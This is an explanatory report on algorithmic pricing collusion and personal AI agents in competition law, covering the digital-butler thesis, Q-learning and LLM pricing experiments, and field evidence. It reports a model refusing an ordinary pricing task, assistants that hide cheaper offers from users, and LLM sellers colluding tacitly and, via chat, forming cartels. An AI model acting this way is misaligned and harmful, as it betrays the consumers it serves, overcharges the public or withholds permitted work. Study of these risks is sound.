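# Digital butlers, algorithmic collusion and personal AI agents in competition law

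## Ezrachi and Stucke's 2016 warnings about digital butlers and colluding algorithms

Competition law, or antitrust law in the United States, limits what firms may do to avoid competing with one another. Its strictest rule forbids rivals to agree on prices. Lawmakers wrote that rule for markets in which people set prices and did the shopping. Software now does much of both. Sellers run programs that watch rivals' prices and adjust the seller's prices within milliseconds, and consumers have assistants that search, recommend and buy. In 2016 two competition lawyers, Ariel Ezrachi of the University of Oxford and Maurice Stucke of the University of Tennessee, published *Virtual Competition*, a book warning that both kinds of software could leave consumers worse off while markets still looked competitive.

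In 2016, Ezrachi and Stucke feared that rival sellers' pricing agents, the software that sets their prices, would stop undercutting one another. They also feared that a digital butler, an assistant that a platform such as Google or Amazon supplies to a consumer, would serve the platform at the consumer's expense. The present form of the digital butler is the personal AI agent, an AI system that acts for a consumer, for example by comparing offers and buying.

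### Why the law punishes agreements but not matching prices

In an invented example, two petrol stations face each other on a remote road. At £1.40 a litre, neither owner could earn more today by changing price if the other kept theirs the same. This is the competitive price, which economists call the one-shot Nash equilibrium. Someone who owned both stations would charge the price that maximised their combined profit, say £1.70, which is the monopoly price. Any price above £1.40 is supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

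At £1.70, each owner has a reason to cut to £1.65, because that would win most of the other's customers for the day. If the owners meet and promise each other to hold the price, that is explicit collusion, and they are a cartel. Drivers pay the same £1.70 if the owners never speak but each holds the price, expecting that the other would respond to a cut with another cut and both would then earn less. This is tacit collusion, which lawyers also call conscious parallelism.

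Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, requires proof of an agreement, and most other jurisdictions require something similar. Stucke (2023), in *Written Testimony of Maurice E. Stucke*, quoted to a Senate subcommittee the US Supreme Court's 1993 statement that tacit collusion is "not in itself unlawful". Ezrachi and Stucke (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, give the usual reason: the law cannot condemn a firm for behaving rationally and independently. No court could sensibly order an owner to ignore the prices a rival posts across the road. Agreements are also hard to prove, since equal prices look much the same whether rivals conspired, watched each other or faced the same costs. Tacit collusion can still be harmful, and authorities may oppose a merger because it would make tacit collusion more likely.

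The gap in the law matters less where tacit collusion is hard to sustain. Tacit collusion works best with few sellers, near-identical products, and prices that rivals can see and respond to quickly. Stucke gave the senators the example of petrol on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts. He and Ezrachi worried that software would create these conditions in markets that had lacked them.

### Four scenarios for colluding algorithms

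Ezrachi and Stucke had circulated a working paper on collusion by May 2015. Their framework divides algorithmic collusion (collusion that pricing software carries out, helps or learns) into four scenarios.

In the scenario Ezrachi and Stucke call Messenger, people form an ordinary cartel and use software to run it. In a real example from 2015, the US Department of Justice charged David Topkins, who had agreed with other sellers on the prices of posters on Amazon Marketplace and, with them, adopted pricing algorithms to coordinate their price changes. In an older case, according to the US government, airlines negotiated fare rises in the early 1990s through a shared computer system, using the first and last ticket dates attached to each fare as proposals and replies.

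Hub and Spoke describes competitors who use the same outside algorithm to set their prices. Ezrachi and Stucke's example was Uber, whose software sets the fare for drivers who might otherwise compete on price. A single driver's contract with Uber may be harmless, but many such contracts together might have the effect of a cartel, with the software company at the centre. Whether they amount to a cartel depends a good deal on what the algorithm's designers and users intended. Ezrachi and Stucke raised this question about Uber but did not claim to answer it.

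In the Predictable Agent scenario, firms never agree on anything. Each independently installs software that reacts to rivals in a foreseeable way, for instance by matching every price cut at once. A fuel station's discount attracts a day of extra customers if the station across the road takes a day to respond, but almost none if it responds in seconds, so nobody offers one. Fast responses also make price rises safer. A seller that once had to announce an increase thirty days ahead and wait for the reaction can now try one for a few seconds and withdraw it if nobody follows. In 2023 Stucke told the Senate that fast algorithms could extend tacit collusion to markets with as many as eight rivals.

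Most of this reasoning came from the US agencies' 2010 merger guidelines, which list the conditions that make coordination between firms more likely. Ezrachi and Stucke argued that pricing software would create those conditions. This inference is sensible but not certain, and it depends on products being similar and sellers being able to see one another's prices.

Digital Eye is the most speculative of the four scenarios. A firm gives a self-learning system a goal such as maximum profit, and the system learns by trial and error that undercutting rivals is unprofitable. Nobody has agreed to anything, and nobody intended the result or could have predicted when it would happen. Ezrachi and Stucke could point to Google's Deep Q-network, which had learned to play Atari games without instructions for each move. They also cited a pricing algorithm on Amazon that had raised the price of a biology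 book, *The Making of a Fly*, to $23,698,655.93. But that price was a runaway error, which is not evidence that software can find a profitable high price and maintain it. Calvano and co-authors later ran the first detailed test, in experiments with a trial-and-error learning method called Q-learning.

*AI and collusion* (2026), an article by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), still sorts the risks into the framework's four categories.

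### How a digital butler could turn against its user

Stucke and Ezrachi (2016), in *Is Your Digital Assistant Devious?*, published that August, asked whether digital assistants that anticipate people's needs might also limit competition and transfer users' wealth to the assistants' providers. Gal and Elkin-Koren (2017), in *Algorithmic Consumers*, credit the phrase "digital butler" to a May 2016 *Guardian* article by Danny Yadron.

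*The Rise of the Machines*, published on Oxford Law Blogs that October, sets out the steps, starting with convenience. An assistant that controls the heating, plays music and suggests restaurants is hard to switch off, and people come to rely on it for shopping and news as well. The more they rely on it, the less they search the web, read independent reviews or use price-comparison sites, so they lose track of what else is on offer. Meanwhile, the platform learns enough about users to estimate their reservation price (the most they would pay), how often they look elsewhere, and when their willpower runs low.

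With that knowledge the platform can practise what Ezrachi and Stucke call behavioural discrimination, which means getting people to buy things they would not otherwise have bought, at prices closer to their reservation price. The butler can also favour firms that do business with the platform by recommending their products, interrupting with a "special deal" when the user shows interest in an outside shop, and demoting or hiding other offers, all in the name of personalisation. The platform becomes a gatekeeper, a firm that controls sellers' access to consumers.

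Two things then keep users with the same butler. One is the effort of training a new one, a point Stucke and Ezrachi (2017) added in a fuller version of the argument, *How Digital Assistants Can Harm our Economy, Privacy, and Democracy*. The other is that more users produce more data, which improves the assistant and attracts more users. In the same paper, Stucke and Ezrachi expected this feedback to undermine attempts to curb an assistant's power.

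In an invented example that combines these steps, Anna needs a vacuum cleaner and would pay up to £200. An independent shop sells a good one for £150. Two years ago she would have found it on a comparison site, but now she asks her digital butler, at eleven at night. The platform's records show that she has not opened a comparison site for eight months, seldom turns down a late-evening suggestion, and paid £190 for her last household appliance. The butler leaves out the £150 offer and suggests an equivalent model for £189 from a shop that advertises with the platform, next to a £230 model that makes it look cheap. Anna pays £39 more than she had to and is pleased, because the price was £11 under her limit. A rival assistant might have found the £150 model, but she does not know she overpaid, and avoiding the trouble of teaching a new assistant her habits is worth £60 to her, more than the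 £39 she would have saved.

Charging Anna a higher price works only if she doesn't check prices elsewhere. A comparison site would show her the £150 offer, and she might stop using the butler for good. Someone must also be able to set a price for her individually, either the platform's own shop or a seller with access to her profile. Otherwise, the platform can steer her towards a more expensive product but cannot charge her more than other customers for the same one.

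In 2016, the best-documented step was pricing based on people's willingness to shop around. The American insurer Allstate had used an algorithm that estimated how likely customers were to compare prices before buying, and critics said the resulting premiums ran from 90% below the standard rate to 800% above it. There was also evidence of the platforms' aims, as Google was trying to answer queries directly instead of sending people to other sites, and Facebook meant its assistant, M, to replace most web searches and apps. The evidence that people would trust a butler was thinner, consisting of a remark by Amazon's chief executive about a growing number of marriage proposals to Alexa.

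Ezrachi and Stucke predicted the rest from incentives. Because the platform pays for the butler and users do not, they expected the butler to favor the platform. Neither the 2016 post nor the 2017 version names an assistant that had hidden a cheaper offer from its user.

Ezrachi and Stucke thought the largest dangers were political. A platform that chooses people's news could sway their beliefs and votes. They cited the psychologist Robert Epstein, who reported that manipulated search rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Google had already used its homepage to rally users against the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill before Congress.

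### Could buyers' software protect them?

Michal Gal and Niva Elkin-Koren, law professors at the University of Haifa, were more optimistic about much the same technology. Their "algorithmic consumer" identifies a need, searches for the best purchase and completes the transaction. It can compare far more offers than a person would and read the contract terms, and it does not buy on impulse.

An algorithm can also pool buyers. When it buys for a large group, sellers see a single customer and not each member's habits and reservation price, which they need for behavioural discrimination. Gal and Elkin-Koren admit that some people would lose by this, because price discrimination also gives discounts to those who would otherwise not buy. A large group can also bargain. The software might detect a cartel, or tacit collusion among sellers, and refuse to buy until prices fell. In that case the consumer's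 agent would be a remedy for collusion, Ezrachi and Stucke's other worry.

The disagreement is about who supplies the agent. Gal and Elkin-Koren generally assume that the agent's provider doesn't also sell the goods, and they accept that the incentives change when one company does both. They also concede that most of the entry barriers exist: the big platforms control app stores and operating systems, their assistants are the default, and a user who leaves may lose a personal history that took years to build. Even so, they wrote of Ezrachi and Stucke's vision, "We are not so pessimistic, at least not in the long run." They expected useful data to spread to cars, homes and appliances, where no one firm could control all the sensors. And if people came to see the platforms' butlers as serving sellers, they might prefer agents written solely for their own benefit. This last hope is the weak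 one, as Anna's case shows. She doesn't suspect her butler, because it never showed her the cheaper machine.

The technology industry trusted competition between assistants. Project DISCO's *Digital Assistants*, a 2017 blog post, listed Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Samsung and Apple, with Facebook soon to follow, as direct competitors with different businesses to protect, and called lock-in a "debatable" concept. That competition was real and has not obviously faded. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a paper from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, used app-store data on seven major AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 and did not find a winner-take-all market. This counts against the prediction that one or two assistants would quickly shut out the rest, but it is weaker evidence about whether assistants steer users. Competition pushes companies to fix faults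 that customers can notice, such as slow or foolish answers, but several competing assistants could each favour their own partners without losing many users over it.

Gal has since become more worried. In *Fueling Concentration*, Agranat and Gal (2025) argue that the bargaining power of pooled buyers could itself produce a dominant agent. The agent with the most users gets the best terms from sellers, those terms attract more users, and smaller agents fall behind even if their technology is as good. An agent can have this power without a large share of any one market. In their example, an agent that acts for 20% of flashlight buyers, 15% of tomato buyers and 10% of mug buyers can press a retailer that sells all three much harder than those shares suggest. The agent might then keep the gains instead of passing them on. This too is a prediction based on theory, without market data. Agranat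 and Gal also take up Ezrachi and Stucke's point that if only a handful of agents remain, they might coordinate with one another, which would combine the two dangers Ezrachi and Stucke warned about in 2016.

In *Antitrust & AI supply chains* (2025), Stucke and Ezrachi ask whether the large general-purpose models behind today's assistants will unseat Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft or entrench them further. They note that these firms have kept their power through years of lawsuits and new regulation, and that better analytics may now work even with relatively little data, which would make a reservation price easier to estimate. They advise acting early, because keeping a market open to challengers is far easier than reopening it.

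## Experiments with Q-learning pricing algorithms and evidence from real markets

Ezrachi and Stucke's Digital Eye scenario, in which self-learning programs learn that undercutting is unprofitable, was a conjecture in 2016, and several economists doubted it. Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steven Tadelis asked in the title of a 2018 paper whether collusion was "really inevitable", and Ulrich Schwalbe was also sceptical in a 2019 article. Coordination is difficult because many prices above the competitive one can last if every seller expects them to, so sellers who cannot talk must still settle on compatible prices and on a response to price cuts. People are bad at this; in early laboratory experiments, two sellers often colluded tacitly, three rarely did, and four or more almost never did.

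In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether pricing algorithms would learn to collude when competing in a simulated market. The algorithms used Q-learning, a method dating from 1989. They could not communicate, and they had no information about how demand worked and no instructions to collude.

### How a Q-learning seller learns

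Each program keeps a table with one row for each possible situation, defined by the prices the two sellers charged in the previous period. Each seller can choose from 15 prices, so there are 225 situations. Each row has 15 entries, one for each price the program could charge next, for a total of 3,375. An entry, or Q-value, is the program's current estimate of the total profit from charging that price now and choosing well afterwards.

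After each period the program updates the one entry it has just tried:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next state)

The learning rate, α, is the weight on the latest experience. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit next period.

In an invented example, both sellers charged 1.78 last period and the program now tries 1.70. Its table entry for that cut is 5.00. The cut wins some customers and earns 0.34, slightly more than the 0.32 from staying at 1.78. But in the situation that follows, the best entry is only 4.60, because the rival has tended to respond there with a low price. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new entry for the cut is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 4.60), or about 4.96. The entry falls even though the cut raised profit this period. After enough updates like this, the program stops undercutting, without any concept of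 an agreement.

The program sometimes picks a price at random, because if it always chose the highest entry, it would learn nothing about the others. The probability of a random choice starts at 1 and falls as e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far and β sets how fast it falls. In the case Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, β is 0.000004, so about two in three choices are still random after 100,000 periods and about one in fifty after a million.

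### The two-seller market

Customers in the simulated market choose between two similar products or buy nothing. The share who buy from seller i follows a standard formula called logit demand:

share of i = e^((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / (e^((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + e^((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ))

Here p is price, a is quality, μ measures how different the products seem to customers, and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. In the baseline, each product costs 1 to supply and has quality 2, with μ = 0.25 and a₀ = 0.

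The competitive price is then about 1.47. Each seller serves 47% of customers and earns 0.223 per period. At the monopoly price of about 1.93, each serves 36% and earns 0.337, while the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6% to 27%.

If one seller charges the monopoly price of 1.93, the other's most profitable reply is about 1.66, which earns it roughly 0.41. If the first seller then charges the competitive price forever, the seller that undercut it gains about 0.07 once and loses about 0.11 in every later period. Holding the monopoly price is worth 0.337/(1 − δ) in total, and undercutting is worth 0.41 + δ × 0.223/(1 − δ), so undercutting is less profitable if δ exceeds about 0.4. At the baseline δ of 0.95, holding the monopoly price is worth 6.74 and undercutting is worth 4.65.

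This arithmetic shows that collusion is possible in the market, but not that two programs trying random prices would learn to collude. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of 100 values of α and 100 values of β. They treated a session as finished once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions met this condition.

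### What the programs learned

Calvano and colleagues measured the sellers' success by the profit gain, which is their average profit minus the competitive profit, divided by the difference between monopoly and competitive profit. The profit gain averaged between 70% and 90% across the range of settings, and was 85% in the representative case, with α = 0.15. Sellers would achieve roughly the same 85% gain if both charged 1.78, a fifth more than the competitive price.

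In just over a quarter of sessions, both programs settled permanently on the same price. In the rest, they settled on different prices, moved in cycles, or both. In about half the sessions, each program's strategy was a best reply to the other's at the prices they charged, so the outcome was a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. By Calvano and colleagues' measure, the average program earned only 0.2% less profit than it could have.

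They then varied the representative case one feature at a time:

| Change to the representative case | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 71% |
| Demand varies at random, moderately or strongly | 80% or 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| δ is 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 16% |

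The figure for four sellers is striking compared with the laboratory results for people. It may even be lower than the programs could achieve, because with four sellers each program needs a table of more than 750,000 entries, yet the programs had no more time to explore than before. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more time to explore, the profit gain rose to nearly 75%.

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by a strategy of reward and punishment. Sellers who keep to the high price continue to profit from it, while a seller who cuts its price triggers a price war that costs it more than the cut earned. High prices alone are therefore not enough to show collusion. In 2008 the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning firms restricted output and so raised prices, but the effect was even larger when the programs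 had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Such programs cannot punish a rival for its past behaviour, so they had probably just failed to learn their most profitable output.

Calvano and colleagues concluded from two kinds of evidence that their programs had learned such strategies. When they made punishment useless or impossible, most of the extra profit disappeared. The 16% profit gain at δ = 0.35 is close to the 12% that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the list, and programs without memory did little better than that. The profit gain rose slightly as δ fell further, which fits less well with their conclusion. Calvano and colleagues attribute this rise to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning.

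They also forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When prices started at 1.78, the rival program charged about 1.54 in the next period, almost regardless of the size of the cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profits by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

### Learning time and the choice of algorithm

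At the midpoint of the range of settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. That is more than three years if prices change every two minutes, and nearly a century if they change hourly. Calvano and colleagues call the timescale an open issue, but note that profits started rising long before learning ended. Firms could also train their programs in simulation first. Calvano and colleagues tested how much of that training would carry over by pairing programs from different sessions. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, but much of the loss was reversed in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

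Newer methods reach collusive prices faster than Q-learning. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used neural networks that apply what they learn about one price to nearby prices, whereas Q-learning updates a single entry in a table. The programs could reach a collusive outcome within about 50,000 periods, or six years of hourly prices, but the high prices were mutual best replies in only 36% of tests. Pricing agents built on language models need far fewer periods.

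*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2026) makes a more basic objection, that the programs learn to collude too slowly for it to matter to what the firm wants to maximise. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, profit 100 periods away is worth about 0.6% as much as profit today, so a firm with those preferences would hardly care what happened after 850,000 periods. A real firm that changed prices every few minutes would discount much less per period, but Q-learning works badly when δ is very close to 1.

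The sellers in these experiments also run the same algorithm with the same settings and price list, and start at the same moment. *Artificial Collusion* reports that the first alternative pricing rule tried did better than this algorithm, so a firm would need a reason to keep using it. Den Boer and his co-authors argue that this much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement, which existing law already forbids. This objection is probably the most damaging in practice. Calvano and colleagues list the variety of competing algorithms as an unresolved problem, and *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment in which a neural-network version of Q-learning exploited the slower original instead of colluding with it. It is also unclear whether firms use Q-learning at all, and the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) found little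 evidence that it is widespread in pricing.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes changed what a pricing program learns from each period. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the price the program charged. Their alternative also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's price and updates those estimates too. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) recounts that this brought prices down to the competitive level among programs set to maximize only current profit. Prices had been high because the programs lacked information about the alternatives. The finding means that a programmer's technical choice can determine whether customers pay more, though it does not refute Calvano and colleagues, whose programs also gave weight to future profit. The alternative also requires a model of demand, which a seller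 may not have.

Whether algorithms learn to collude also depends on the market. In Timo Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, sellers take turns setting prices and learn collusive equilibria when there are few possible prices. When there are more, prices move in cycles but still average above the competitive level. Gonzalo Ballestero extended Klein's model to costs that vary at random, so a seller cannot tell whether a rival cut its price to cheat or because its supplies became cheaper. Profits stayed above the competitive level, though greater uncertainty made collusion harder.

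### Do the programs really punish?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the Calvano experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, then switched learning off and examined the finished strategies. The high prices reappeared, as did the price war after a forced cut, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival's price also fell, from about 1.78 to 1.51, before both recovered. Epivent and Lambin had already found this in the same simulated market. A theoretical punishment strategy may respond to any departure from the expected price, including an increase, but human cartels are not known to start price wars because a member charged too much.

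Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer a mechanical explanation. Once learning stops, each program's next price depends only on the last two prices, so any starting point leads to a fixed route through the 225 situations. In 89% of pairs of programs, every route ended at the same place, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had noticed much the same property and took it to mean that cooperation was robust. They also argued that a system simply returning to its resting point would not react to a small price cut with a much deeper one. That argument seems weak for a lookup table, whose entries need not change smoothly from one situation to the next. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, though they took nearly three times as long.

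Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's calculation of the potential gain from cheating is harder to dismiss. Against the partner's fixed strategy, the best possible plan raised a program's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, which seems to contradict the 0.2% reported by Calvano and colleagues. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only a single price change, after which the program returned to its learned strategy, and a sustained series of changes can be profitable even when a single change is not. Their own training procedure also explains part of the gap. In five pairs that they trained until behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the average gain was 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, but on this evidence the programs deter a simple price cut and would be vulnerable to a well-planned one. They keep prices high partly because neither has tried the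 better plan.

The algorithms clearly overcharge in this kind of market, but the size of the overcharge depends on the details of the setup. With 100 possible prices instead of 15, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who stopped training after two million periods, found that prices were only 24% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) adds some mathematical support, deriving conditions under which high prices persist among any number of Q-learning sellers and a minimum probability that such prices emerge.

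### High prices without threats

In October 2025 Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* reported a result suggesting that pricing programs may not be safe to use even if they cannot make threats. The result concerns "no-swap-regret" algorithms. A seller has no swap regret if, looking back, it could not have earned more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it used that price, for example by charging £9 on every day it charged £10. When two such algorithms compete with each other, prices end up competitive.

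In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina, Aaron Roth and two colleagues studied a market in which only one of two sellers uses such a learning algorithm. The other seller picks its price each day at random from a fixed distribution that favours very high prices but includes some lower ones. It cannot threaten its rival, because it ignores what the rival does. Yet its high prices lead the learning algorithm to charge more, and on days when its own price is low, it can undercut the algorithm and take the customers. Both sellers earn nearly the same. The paper proves that neither could do better by switching to any other algorithm, so neither threats nor mistakes can explain the high prices.

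Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, does not accept that this is collusion, which "is a two-way thing". He thinks each seller must be able to avoid colluding by its own choice, and that a seller with no swap regret has done so. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) adds that two sellers cannot both meet a closely related standard while prices stay high, so an audit would catch the one running the lottery. This approach is better at assigning blame than at preventing harm, because customers pay the high price in the meantime. Roth also told Quanta Magazine that being "kind of dumb" has not historically been illegal.

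### Petrol stations and online sellers

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed prices and how fast it responded to rivals. Because stations that adopted the software may differ from other stations, the researchers also used adoption across a brand to predict whether each of its stations had adopted it.

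According to Frick's account of the study, average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing software, while a station that adopted it alone saw no significant change. This comparison is the study's most informative result, because software that only forecast demand better should have helped a lone adopter too. The increase took about two years, or some 17,500 periods at one price change an hour, which is far too few for the Q-learning programs in the simulations to have settled. If the stations' software learned to collude, it either learned faster than those programs or did not start from scratch.

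Automated pricing spread earlier among online sellers. In a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, over a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites a 2022 study by Leon Musolff as finding a phenomenon in Amazon data similar to the German one. Musolff described sellers whose software undercuts rivals for a while and then returns to a high price, often at night, which tempts the rivals to raise their prices too. The software doesn't need to learn this strategy, because a person can write the rule in a few minutes. That makes it closer to Ezrachi and Stucke's Predictable Agent than to their Digital Eye.

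The German results are ambiguous in the same way. The stations' programs may have learned to avoid price wars, or they may have been configured to match every price cut immediately. Rival stations may also have bought their software from the same supplier. Calvano and colleagues could force a price cut and read all 3,375 entries in a program's table, whereas Assad and Musolff had records of the prices sellers charged, which do not show how the software would have responded to price cuts that sellers did not make.

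## Experiments with pricing agents built on language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, doesn't need the long training in the market that a Q-learning program does. It has already learned from a huge amount of text, including textbook accounts of how firms compete. A seller can give it some sales figures, ask it in plain words to maximise profit, and use the first price it suggests. But its behaviour depends on how those instructions, called the prompt, are worded, and nobody can reliably predict how a change of wording will change the price.

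In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether pricing agents built on language models would collude in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They posted the study in early 2024 and added a newer model in an August 2026 revision. They report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu had by then adopted generative AI for pricing.

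### Two GPT-4 sellers

If a model cannot price well without competitors, its high prices are weak evidence of collusion because they may be mistakes. Fish and colleagues therefore first tested five models as monopolists, running each three times for up to 300 rounds. OpenAI's GPT-4 settled close to the profit-maximising price in every run, while GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1, Claude Instant and Llama 2 never did. Two Claude 2.1 runs ended within six rounds because the model refused the task, once explaining that its advice could "take advantage of consumers".

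In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents competed for 300 rounds. Before setting a price, each agent received its unit cost, a price above which nobody would buy, and a record of the last 100 rounds with both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. It also received two notes it had written in the previous round, one with its plans and one with its insights. It then explained its reasoning, rewrote the notes and chose a price. The notes served as memory. In a separate monopoly test, all 12 runs with notes reached the right price, compared with six of 12 without them. The agents did not know the demand formula or that their competitor was software, and they could not send each other messages.

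Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore many strategies. The profit prompt, P1 in the study, added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt, P2, instead allowed "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". It also told the agent to commit to a strategy only once confident that no other strategy earned more. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

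The researchers ran each prompt 21 times and averaged the last 50 rounds. The table shows profit per seller in a market of 100 potential customers.

| Sellers | Average price | Average profit | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.6 | 55% |
| GPT-4, profit prompt | Higher, in some runs above monopoly | Close to monopoly | Not stated |
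| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 | 43% |
| Monopoly level | 1.93 | 33.8 | 100% |

Prices were supracompetitive with both prompts, and clearly higher with the profit prompt. The undercutting prompt did not lower prices by supplying new information. When Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether pricing below a competitor would typically increase sales, agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. When the researchers gave the two sellers different prompts, both charged supracompetitive prices, but the seller with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its rival.

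The GPT-5.2 runs date from February 2026, when that model was OpenAI's flagship. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.2 and GPT-4. The GPT-5.2 sellers earned less than they would have if both had charged their average price of 1.79 in every round. Their profit gain would then have been almost 90%, so some of their prices must have been far from that average.

### Testing for fear of a price war

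The agents write out their plans, which provides evidence that a Q-learning table cannot. Agents with the profit prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars. Because a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choice, Fish and colleagues tested the connection directly. They went back to an early round of each run, erased the agent's notes, inserted a sentence from another run about avoiding a price war, and had the agent set the price again.

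Over 3,024 of these replays, prices rose by an average of 0.039. The rise was 0.058 with the undercutting prompt and 0.020 with the profit prompt, probably because agents with the profit prompt were already avoiding price wars. Inserting sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Even with the undercutting prompt, the average price was 0.22 above the competitive price. These effects are small by comparison, so fear of a price war probably explains only part of this gap.

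There is less evidence that the agents punished price cuts. Fish and colleagues measured how closely each agent's price followed its rival's previous price, whereas Calvano and colleagues had forced a price cut. With the profit prompt, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, an agent's price was about 0.01 lower in the next round. With the undercutting prompt, it was about 0.002 lower. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but such a small response would hardly make undercutting unprofitable.

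The researchers also do not know what in a model's training makes it avoid price wars. One possibility they raise is that models learn it from public documents about antitrust. If so, each new case or study of collusion could make the problem slightly worse.

The wording of the prompt mattered in auctions too. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should push bids up to the item's full value and leave no profit. Agents earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value when their prompts included the accurate reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when the prompts instead included the equally accurate reminder that higher bids are more likely to win.

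### When agents can send messages

Agents that can talk to each other may agree on a price. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated market in which selling agents were told to maximise profit and could use a chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels. One agent proposed, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle" (an ask is the price a seller demands). This is explicit collusion, even though no person took part, so it is not evidence that agents can collude tacitly.

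### Patience, data and the number of sellers

Collusion is easier when two identical sellers compete in an unchanging market. Keppo, Li and colleagues made the sellers less alike in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2025, revised 2026). Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model, and could not send messages. The researchers ran each combination ten times, stopping each run when all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

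They started from a simple theory of when a seller will hold a high price. Suppose that a seller earns D in the round when it undercuts, M per round while both keep the high price, and C per round under competition. If the rival notices a cut with probability ρ and then competes forever, the seller must have a discount factor of at least

δ = (D − M) / (D − M + ρ(M − C))

With the profits in Calvano and colleagues' market, the minimum discount factor (δ) needed to sustain collusion is about 0.4 if the rival always notices a price cut, 0.56 if it notices half the time, and 0.86 if it notices one time in ten. Both sellers must be patient enough, so one impatient seller can end the collusion.

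In the experiments, prompts set the discount factor δ to 0.95 for patient agents and to 0 for impatient ones, so that only the current round's profit counted for the impatient agents.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
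| Two patient, one without its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one on a smaller 14-billion-parameter model | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient agent, one trained Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% |
| The same, with the Q-learning program still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 46% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 23% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 15% |

Differences in patience and data cut the overcharge by more than half, as the theory predicted. A difference in model size hardly changed it, but prices took more than twice as long to settle. Prices never settled with Q-learning programs or with five sellers, so the figure in those rows is the lowest price in the final round.

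The last three rows differ from the published percentages. Keppo and colleagues report 36%, 11% and 3% for three, four and five sellers because they compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under the same demand formula, the competitive price falls to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Measured against the correct competitive price, four sellers overcharged customers by about as much as two did, though they stayed further below their own monopoly price. Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price. The published percentages therefore overstate how much extra sellers protected customers.

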